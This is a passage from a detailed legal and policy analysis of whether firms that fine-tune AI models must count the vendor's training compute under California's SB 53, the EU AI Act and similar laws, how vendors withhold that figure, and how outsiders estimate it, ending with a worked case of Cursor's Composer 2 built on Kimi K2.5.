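In California, whether a fine-tuning firm needs the vendor's figure depends on how one reads two definitions. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates "frontier developers". They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

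The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes "computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning", reinforcement learning, and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as that model's definition requires.

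On one reading, a firm that fine-tunes a model adds its own compute to the vendor's and becomes a frontier developer if the total exceeds 10^26. The main support is the instruction to include the original training run. The words "preceding foundation model" also suggest that the legislature had in mind models built on earlier ones, and it didn't say that the same company must have trained both. This reading also fits the purpose of the threshold, because a model's capabilities depend on all of its training, whoever did it.

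On the other reading, only compute the developer itself used counts. The definition of a frontier developer refers to what "the person has used", and a firm that downloads a model hasn't used the compute that went into it. Under the lineage reading, any firm that fine-tunes a vendor's model already above 10^26 becomes a frontier developer, even if it spends only a few hundred dollars. It would have to publish a report on its slightly altered model as though it had built a new one. The California legislature could have intended this, but that seems unlikely in a law aimed at the largest developers.

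The two definitions fit together best if a model's lineage determines whether it is a frontier model and a firm's own compute determines whether it is a frontier developer. A lightly tuned copy of a frontier model would then still be a frontier model, but the firm that tuned it would have no duties as its developer. On this reading, every phrase in the definitions has an effect. But the definition of a developer refers to the definition of a model for the amount of compute required, and that definition includes the original training run. A lawyer could argue that, because of this cross-reference, the inherited compute also counts toward the firm's total.

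Under the lineage reading, SB 53 sets a cumulative test, so the firm needs B. Under the narrower reading, the firm counts only its own compute against a threshold of 10^26, which very few fine-tuning firms will reach. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can apply them early and simply and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition that depends on another company's confidential figure does badly on all of these criteria.

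### Other approaches

The same legislature had written a much clearer rule for fine-tuning a year earlier. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have been a derivative of the original, and the firm that tuned it would not have become its developer. The firm could have found the compute and cost of its fine-tuning in its own records. The only fact it would have needed about the vendor's training was whether the base model was covered.

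New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Firms that fine-tune models in New York will probably face much the same question about whose compute counts.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, more plainly bases safety duties on the cumulative compute used to train an AI system. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Read literally, the test would require a Korean firm that fine-tunes a foreign model to include the foreign vendor's compute. The added conditions make the test less mechanical, but the firm would still need the vendor's figure.

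The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while exempting published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. If a firm had downloaded an exempt model, trained it further and kept the result private, its new weights would no longer have been published, so the exemption alone couldn't have settled whether they were controlled. Under a purely cumulative count, which adds the original training compute to the firm's own, even a trivial amount of fine-tuning could have made the model a controlled item.

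### One firm under all the tests

Suppose a firm adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a closed model. That is nearly 1,900 times as much as the Nova Lite job and would cost about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The vendor doesn't publish B, but the firm is confident it lies between 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Assume all of this compute went directly into updating the weights, so that the EU's two ways of counting give the same figure.

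The EU tests divide the range into four parts:

| If B is | Is F more than a third of B? | Is B + F more than 10^25? | The firm's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model |
| Above 7 × 10^24 but below 9 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| 9 × 10^24 to 10^25 | No | Yes | Normally not a provider, although the modified model is above the line |
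| Above 10^25, up to 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes, and so is the base model | Normally not a provider |

The firm could have no duties as a provider, light ones or the full set, and its own records can't tell it which. The heaviest duties come in the middle of the range, not at either end. If the firm assumed the lowest plausible B, it would conclude that it was the provider of an ordinary model, and if it assumed the highest, it would conclude that it wasn't a provider. Both guesses miss the possibility that it has systemic-risk duties. (If a modifier can neither know nor estimate B, the Commission replaces one third of B with a fixed default threshold.)

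Knowing the base model's class would help the firm only if the model was in the systemic-risk class because its compute exceeded 10^25. A third of B would then be more than 3.3 × 10^24. F is below that, so the firm normally wouldn't be a provider. If the firm learned that the base model's compute was below 10^25, the other three rows would all remain possible.

Outside the EU, the same firm's total is at most 2.3 × 10^25, even with the highest value of B. That is less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The firm is below the threshold under both readings of SB 53, and it would also be below SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning, because F is a tenth of that limit. The result is uncertain without the vendor's figure only when the range for B includes the value at which the result changes.

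If the firm's compute F and the base model's compute B are both ten times larger, F is 3 × 10^25 operations and B is between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The base model is now certainly in the EU's systemic-risk class, but the firm still can't tell whether it becomes a provider, because that happens only if B is below 9 × 10^25. The firm also can't tell where it stands under the lineage reading of SB 53 or South Korea's compute criterion, where the answer changes when B reaches about 7 × 10^25. Under the narrower reading of SB 53, it is clearly out of scope because its own compute is less than a third of the threshold. Under SB 1047, its status would have been uncertain even though the test uses the firm's own compute. The firm has done enough fine-tuning to meet that threshold, but the rule applies only if the base model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the vendor hasn't said whether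 it did.

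## Why the vendor's figure does not reach the fine-tuning firm

The EU AI Act requires most vendors to record how much compute they used to train a model, so for many closed models, vendors have already documented the figure that a fine-tuning firm needs. But they have to show it only to regulators, and the documentation they must give other companies does not have to include it. Vendors can publish the figure, though few do.

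### What the two annexes list

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documentation. The first is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises model providers) and national authorities, who can see it on request. The second is for companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems.

*Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the regulators' version. These include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), training time, energy consumption, and the numbers of parameters and data points.

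The documentation for downstream companies follows Annex XII of the EU AI Act, which does not mention compute, training time or energy. The first part of the annex calls for a general description of the model: its intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date and distribution, how it works with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and its licence. The second part covers the technical means for integrating the model, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the training data, but not the number of data points, which regulators can see.

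A downstream company is entitled to the number of parameters, P, in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, but not to the number of training tokens, D. It gets none of the inputs for the formula based on chips and hours.

The list suits the readers that legislators had in mind. A company that puts a chatbot on its website needs to know what the model accepts and what the licence allows, but has no use for a compute figure. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission didn't adopt the one-third test until July 2025. The annex's drafters therefore could not have known that some downstream firms would need the vendor's training compute to work out their own legal status. The annex sets only a minimum, so a vendor may add the figure, but the annex doesn't require it.

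### The Model Documentation Form

Vendors can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). It includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, with ticks beside each item to show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", meaning companies that build the model into a system. Training compute is not ticked for downstream providers.

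| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
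| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |

Downstream providers also don't receive the figures from which they could easily work out the compute. Chip-days alone would be enough. If a vendor reported 200,000 days on Nvidia H100 chips, a firm could use the Commission's peak speed and 50% utilisation to calculate about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm could also make a rougher estimate from energy use. The form lets vendors estimate energy from computing resources, and a firm could reverse that calculation.

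Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", but the form gives downstream providers only one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion, and the highest range covers anything above a trillion. A firm could argue that the Act entitles it to the actual number, but it would still lack D, the number of training tokens.

Some compliance guides nevertheless send fine-tuning firms to this form. In *Fine-Tuning Foundation Models Under the EU AI Act*, Wondrasek (2026) tells readers to get the base model's figure from the vendor's form or technical specification, and says that vendors had to disclose training compute by August 2025. The form does contain the figure, but vendors have to disclose it only to regulators who ask, so the fine-tuning firm has no right to that part of the form. Wondrasek concedes that many vendors haven't published the data and suggests requiring it by contract. This is better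 advice, because nothing in the form prevents a vendor from agreeing.

Some vendors may not have a compute figure on file yet because, according to the European Commission, those whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A firm that fine-tunes one of these older models and puts the modified version on the market now does not get that delay.

### Asking the vendor directly

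The European Union's code also lets downstream providers request information beyond what the form offers. Vendors that have signed the code must normally reply within 14 days. The information must be necessary for the downstream provider to understand the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to integration, and to comply with the AI Act.

A firm near the one-third limit has a reasonable argument for requesting the vendor's training compute, B, under this rule, since it needs B to tell whether it has a provider's duties. But the vendor would probably have enough grounds to refuse. Knowing B helps little with integrating a model, and the code joins the two purposes with "and", so the vendor could insist that a request serve both. It could also deny that B is necessary, because the European Commission provides a default threshold for firms that don't know the figure. One of the Commission's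 reasons for using the default is that the vendor has not communicated the value, so the Commission evidently expects some vendors to withhold B.

The code also makes these requests subject to the protection of trade secrets, and it binds only its signatories. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, notes that Meta declined to sign and that xAI agreed to sign only the security chapter. Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office if a vendor breaks the Act, but a vendor that withholds B from them probably hasn't broken it.

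### Firms that only retrain a model

Companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system are entitled to the downstream documentation and have the right to request more. A fine-tuning firm may have no such intention. The European Commission recognises this possibility when it describes downstream actors as modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system". On a literal reading, the vendor owes a firm that only modifies the model no documentation, not even the parameter range.

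A company like Nous Research could be in this position. Nous fine-tuned Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and released the result for others to use. Cursor is in a stronger position because it puts its models into its own coding tool. The modified model is built from the original's weights, so it would seem strained for a vendor to object that Cursor integrates only the modified model.

Firms further down the chain usually learn even less. Dalerci and colleagues found that fine-tuning companies typically document their own changes but don't repeat what the original developer disclosed about data or compute. The Nous model had the lowest transparency score of the 39 models they assessed, 18 out of 42. EU law largely permits this omission, because a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification. A company that trains the Nous model further would have to ask Mistral for B, and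 it may have no contract with them.

### The open-source exemption

A vendor of an open-source model may not have to record its training compute. The AI Act exempts such vendors from both sets of documentation, as long as the model doesn't pose systemic risk. To qualify, the vendor must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not its training compute. The European Commission explains that information about use covers the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and how to integrate it.

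The exemption is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open". A vendor doesn't qualify if it charges for the model, or if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. Vendors who release weights on such terms must produce both sets of documentation. The AI Office can then get the training compute figure, B, from them, but their customers still can't.

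The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that open release already ensures a high level of transparency. But the released files show a model's size and design, not its training compute. The Commission makes a similar point about training data, though not about compute. Open-source vendors must therefore still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy.

The exemption normally covers only models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so it implies an upper limit on B. A firm that adds more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to an exempt model therefore knows that it has used more than a third of B, but a firm that adds less can't tell from the exemption whether it has passed a third.

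### What vendors publish voluntarily

The December 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues has nine yes-or-no questions on compute. They cover topics such as the amount used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, training time, the company that supplied the machines, and energy and water use. Seven of the 13 developers submitted their own reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each answer separately and settled any disagreements.

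The average score on compute was 26%. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, received full marks and were the only developers to disclose the compute used for the final training run. DeepSeek scored 44%, while Meta and AI21 Labs scored 22%. Amazon, Google, Alibaba and xAI each earned one point for naming their compute supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Wan and colleagues add that the developers least open about compute tend to be those whose models used the most, by outside estimates.

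In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 questions from the same index to 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 families of models that anyone can download, using documents available up to late August 2026. An AI model did the first round of coding, and both researchers checked every answer. Only two of the 41 met the standard for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. That count slightly overstates the secrecy, because some developers gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough detail to qualify. Disclosure can also lapse between versions. OLMo, one of the most thoroughly documented families in the sample, met the standard with its second version but not its third.

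However, 37 of the 41 disclosed the size of their training data, including 23 of the 27 that released weights without most of the data and code behind them. A firm that downloads one of these models can read P from the files and find D in the vendor's report, which is enough for a first estimate of pre-training compute. That estimate omits reinforcement learning and other later training.

Signing the EU's code doesn't seem to make vendors disclose more publicly. Dalerci and colleagues checked public documents for the 39 models in their study against 21 questions, nearly all taken from the Model Documentation Form. The models averaged 97% on architecture but only 11.5% on compute and energy. On the compute and energy questions, models from companies that had signed the code averaged 5.6%, and the rest averaged 16.7%. Dalerci and colleagues think the gap exists because more of the non-signatories'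 models are open-weight. The code requires signatories to document compute for regulators but only encourages them to consider publishing it, so the low scores aren't evidence that signatories are breaking the code. Some of the models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, also predate it.

Less is publicly known about the training compute of closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that mark but lacked confirmed training details. It published these counts in *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, not long after the American executive order of 2023. Developers had probably disclosed the compute for fewer than 81 models, since Epoch AI also makes its own estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data as of February 2026, notes that developers of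 recent American models have not directly reported their training compute.

Many developers now release models with system cards, which describe the models' tests and safeguards, but this added documentation hasn't brought more information about compute. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper, withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute from its technical report, and has since spread its documentation across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

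When a developer publishes a release report under California's SB 53, readers can infer that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but the law doesn't require the developer to state the amount.

### The case for keeping the figure secret

Vendors have a serious argument for confidentiality, because competitors can use a compute figure to estimate other details of how a model was trained. Suppose a vendor announces that it trained a closed model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a competitor guesses from the model's price and speed that about 100 billion parameters are active for each token. The competitor can then divide the compute by 6 × 10^11 to estimate that the vendor used roughly 10 trillion training tokens.

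The competitor can also judge the vendor's efficiency. If it needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to build an equally good model, it knows that a method three times as efficient exists and is worth looking for. Figures for successive releases would show how quickly the vendor was increasing its training compute, and perhaps how much it planned to use next. Wan and colleagues suggest that large investments may lead companies to see compute as a core competitive advantage and deliberately keep it secret.

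This argument is much weaker for vendors that release weights and publish the size of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that the size of a dataset gives a general estimate of the compute used to train on it. If P and D are both public, keeping the pre-training total secret protects almost nothing. Such a vendor may still want to hide how much reinforcement learning it did, but that is a much narrower claim to confidentiality.

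Outsiders' estimates of training compute are often poor, so a vendor can still have something to protect, although advocates of disclosure commonly reply that such estimates already exist. The database behind Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* labels a record "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A competitor would learn a good deal from replacing a speculative estimate with the true figure. The advocates' reply works best for models where the estimate is already close, but publishing the figure would help least for those models, because fine-tuning firms could use the estimate instead.

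Vendors could instead disclose a rounded figure, like the one national authorities already receive. If a competitor knows only that B is between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, its estimate of the training data is uncertain by a factor of ten, and it learns little about efficiency. Most fine-tuning firms could still use that range to work out whether they had passed the limit of a third of B, which would be between 3.3 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Nova Lite job from earlier, at about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, is far below both values. But a firm that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP would not know whether it had passed the limit.

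Vendors can also appeal to trade-secret law. In the EU, information generally qualifies as a trade secret if it isn't widely known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. An undisclosed compute figure could well meet this test. Trade-secret status protects the vendor against theft and leaks, but it doesn't prevent legislators from requiring disclosure, and they already require vendors to disclose the figure to regulators. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also apply to what vendors give downstream providers, so a customer can receive the figure while it remains confidential. The *Model Documentation Form* already entitles downstream providers to a general description of how the vendor filtered and processed its training data, which many vendors would also consider sensitive.

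Regulators receive the vendor's figure only in some cases, although supporters of disclosure sometimes say that they receive it anyway. Vendors must notify the Commission of their compute when a model meets the systemic-risk threshold. Below it, they provide the figure only if the AI Office asks, and exempt open-source vendors may not have documented it. Where regulators do have the figure, the vendor can't claim that it is too difficult to produce. But regulators must keep it confidential and don't compete with the vendor, so their access doesn't show that customers could have the figure without harm.

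The vendor's best argument for withholding the figure may be that its customers are often its rivals. A firm that uses more than a third as much compute as the base model did is a substantial AI developer. Cursor, which is well past that limit on its own figures, competes with model vendors that offer their own coding tools. So the firms with the strongest legal need for B are also best able to exploit it commercially. A confidentiality agreement would help, but a vendor with thousands of customers would struggle to trace a leaked number to its source. However, the Commission expects few firms to come near the limit for now, so a vendor could give the figure to those firms alone and have far fewer agreements to police.

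## Estimating a figure the vendor has not published

The European Commission expects a firm that can't get the vendor's figure for training compute, B, to try to estimate it before using the default threshold. How well it can estimate B depends mostly on what the vendor has released. If the vendor has published the weights and a detailed technical report, an outsider can often calculate the pre-training total quite closely. For a closed model, even specialists' estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or ten.

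### Models with public weights

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, P, so the only missing value in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D is the number of training tokens, D. That number varies widely between models of similar size. The Commission works through six language models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. A firm that knew only the parameter count and guessed 11 trillion tokens could be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 in either direction.

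A published dataset size can also mislead, because some developers train on the same data many times. In one of the Commission's examples, the dataset had only 61 billion tokens, but the developer trained on it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. A firm that used the dataset's size as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills in its database of AI models, avoids this error by multiplying the dataset's size by the number of passes.

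Choosing P can be difficult too. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. The Commission gives its formula only for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters. For mixtures of experts, Epoch AI counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so a firm that used the total would overestimate the compute more than thirtyfold.

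Some vendors publish machine time instead of tokens. OpenAI, for example, reported that training its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. To convert hours into operations, a firm needs the utilisation, which Epoch AI says is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, and the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and about twice that in 8-bit. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so OpenAI's 2.1 million hours could represent from 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP (16-bit at 30% utilisation) to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP (8-bit at 50%). Because this method relies on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to calculate operations from parameters and tokens when it has both.

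An estimate based only on pre-training tokens leaves out the compute used for post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). This omission used to matter little because, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers of most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use much more compute on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. For a recent model, an estimate from pre-training tokens alone is best treated as a lower limit on total training compute.

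### Closed models

For a closed model, a firm usually knows neither P nor D. The service's price and speed give some indication of P, because a model with more active parameters needs more operations per token and so tends to be slower and more expensive to run. Cursor used price similarly in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It couldn't find out how many operations its competitors' models used, so it compared their cost per task.

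But a price also depends on the vendor's profit margin, its hardware and how many requests it can process at once. A firm also can't infer from price or speed how long the vendor trained the model. Suppose a firm correctly infers that a model has 100 billion active parameters, and thinks the vendor used between 10 and 40 trillion tokens. Its range for B is then 6 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

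Vendors' remarks about training costs can narrow the range a little. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25. Vendors also sometimes compare one model's compute with another's. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's figure, so Epoch AI applied the 40% to its own estimate for GPT-4, which gave 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then assumed that Inflection had used at least as much compute as for its previous, weaker model, and raised its estimate to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

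When vendors reveal almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It first collected scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions) for models whose training compute it knew. It kept only models trained at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, because better methods let developers reach the same score with less compute. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to compute, then used the curve to convert GPT-4.5's score into a compute estimate. Its final estimate, the median across all the tests, was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

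To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Some of these errors would matter legally, because the method placed two models above the EU's threshold when they are below it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

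Evidence about OpenAI's hardware suggests a higher figure for GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (the 10th and 90th percentiles). It based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate cost, but the hardware formula can convert them to operations. In 16-bit format, the low values give 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and the high values give 7 × 10^26 at 50%. Both results are extremes, because every input has to be low or high at once, but even the lower one is above the estimate from benchmarks.

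The benchmark method works even less well for reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, yet GPT-5 performed better on many tasks. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new post-training techniques allow a developer to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A curve fitted to older models would probably have given GPT-5 a higher compute estimate than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI therefore doesn't use the method for reasoning models. It lists several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as probably above 10^25 FLOP, but gives no figure. Most leading closed models now use reasoning, so benchmark scores are of little help in estimating compute for the models that firms most want to build on.

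### The 30% margin and the one-third test

The Commission allows providers a 30% margin when they estimate their own models' compute, partly because they have to make some estimates before training is complete.

A vendor with good records should be able to meet this standard. An outsider can sometimes meet it too, if the vendor has published the chip type, the hours and the number format. If the outsider assumes 40% utilisation and the true figure is between 30% and 50%, the error is at most 25% of the estimate.

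Most outside estimates are much less certain. Even Epoch AI's "confident" label allows for an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, and about one estimate in ten should fall outside its label's range. (The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and data figures, so the compute figure itself may be better than its label.) Because the one-third limit is a fixed fraction of B, it has the same proportional error as B. For an estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the ranges are:

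| Accuracy of the estimate | B could be | One third of B could be |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30% | 7.0 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Within a factor of 2.2, the benchmark method's average error | 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 to 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Within a factor of 3 ("confident") | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Within a factor of 10 ("likely") | 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
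| Within a factor of 31 ("speculative") | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^27 |

With a factor of 3, a firm whose own compute, F, is below 1.1 × 10^25 is under the limit, and a firm above 10^26 is over it. For any F in between, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the firm is over the limit. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, this range corresponds to about $8 million to $70 million of training. Few fine-tuning firms spend even $8 million, so a poor estimate is good enough for most of them. With a speculative estimate, however, the range begins at about $750,000.

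A firm inside the band can work out how likely it is to be over the limit. Suppose it adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than a third of B only if B is below 6 × 10^25. If errors in the estimate of B are log-normal, so that the estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, the chance that the firm is over the limit is about 22%. If it added 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance would be 50%. The Commission doesn't specify how confident a firm has to be, but it relies on providers' "best judgement" elsewhere, so a firm could reasonably argue that it may act on its central estimate. That would still be risky, because the AI Office can ask the vendor for the real figure later.

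Some doubt would remain even if every vendor published a figure that met the Commission's standard. If F and B can each be 30% too high or too low, the true ratio could be from 0.54 (0.7 / 1.3) to 1.86 (1.3 / 0.7) times the calculated one. A firm that calculated a ratio between 0.18 and 0.62 could have a true ratio above or below one third.

### When a firm "cannot estimate"

A firm may use the default threshold only if the Commission can't expect the firm to know B and the firm "cannot estimate it". The Commission refers firms to its annex on estimating compute, but doesn't say how accurate an estimate must be to count.

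On a strict reading, the 30% margin also applies here, because it appears in the same annex. Nearly every firm that builds on a closed model would then be unable to estimate B and would use the default. On a loose reading, any defensible figure is an estimate. The default would then rarely apply to a well-known model, because the firm could look up Epoch AI's figure. But the firm might have to base its legal position on a number that could be wrong by a factor of 31.

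The strict reading fits the text better, although the Commission seems to have written the margin for companies estimating their own models' compute from their own records. A more practical test would be whether the firm's estimate is precise enough to show if it is over the limit. A firm that adds 10^22 FLOP to a model that must have taken at least 10^24 to train can tell that it is below the limit, even if it has little idea how much more the training took. A firm that adds 2 × 10^25 to a model that took somewhere between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 can't tell, and could reasonably be considered unable to estimate B. The Commission hasn't adopted this approach, but it has said that it will assess individual cases.

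The choice of reading matters because the default can be far from a third of the estimated B. A firm that would do better under the default has a reason not to look hard for evidence. The word "cannot" presumably means that a firm couldn't qualify for the default by ignoring a technical report the vendor had published. A cautious firm would record the sources it checked, the range it estimated and why it couldn't narrow that range further.

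### Composer 2

Cursor could have estimated B for Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. Moonshot AI, the vendor of the base model, published most of the necessary figures in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot began with an earlier model, Kimi K2, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so this training took 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

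That isn't all of the base compute, however. Moonshot took a checkpoint from near the end of Kimi K2's training and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. It then added about 700 billion tokens, including long documents and videos. Cursor's vice-president had said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base, which makes F three times B. The extra tokens roughly double all the results:

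| | Kimi K2's training only | With Kimi K2.5's further training |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 30.7 trillion |
| Base compute, B | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's compute, F (3 × B) | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

These are calculations from the two companies' statements, not a regulator's finding. In both columns, F is nine times the one-third limit and the total is above 10^25. If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model and Cursor has placed it on the EU market, Cursor would normally be its provider, and the law would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

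The figure of 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP for B is probably somewhat low. The formula omits the extra compute needed for long inputs, but this matters little here because Moonshot used long inputs for only about 2% of the tokens. More importantly, Moonshot gives no totals for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also generated fine-tuning data with Kimi K2 and several other models, and the compute used to do so would count towards the cumulative total if the data is private. If these items came to more than 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, Kimi K2.5 would itself be above the systemic-risk threshold.

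Outsiders know much less about F. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The report names the chips used for the continued pre-training, Nvidia B300s, and describes the number formats in detail. But it doesn't state how many tokens or chips Cursor used, or for how long, so outsiders can't calculate F with either formula and can estimate it only from the vice-president's remark.

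That remark is hard to interpret. Cursor hasn't said what value of B it used to work out the share. If it counted only Kimi K2's original training, F would be 8.6 × 10^24 and the true B 5.9 × 10^24. Cursor would then have added about one and a half times the base compute rather than three times, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. It may also have compared chip-hours or spending rather than operations. Reinforcement learning usually achieves fewer operations per chip-hour than pre-training, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so a comparison of chip-hours would exaggerate F.

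There is some reason to suspect this happened. If Cursor had used all 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of compute for ordinary training, it would have processed about 92 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot did. If it had used it all for reinforcement learning, which takes two extra operations per parameter to generate each token, it would have processed about 69 trillion. The true number could be lower, since long programming sessions take more operations per token than the formula includes, but this still seems like a lot for a specialised coding model.

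The legal conclusions don't depend on the exact figure, though. If B is 5.9 × 10^24, the estimate of F would have to be more than four times too high for the total to be below 10^25, and more than nine times too high for F to be less than a third of B.

It's less clear whether Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, but the Commission would probably regard it as one. The Commission counts code as text, so a model that writes code and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train meets its indicator. However, a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, is not general-purpose, regardless of its compute. Cursor could point out that it trained Composer 2 specifically for software engineering. But that field involves a wide range of tasks, and Cursor's own report mentions answering questions and writing plans. Composer 2 also started as a general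 model, and Cursor's training is unlikely to have removed most of its other abilities.

Cursor could instead accept that the model is general-purpose and try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. It would then have to explain why it called Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model" in its own report.

### If the base had been closed

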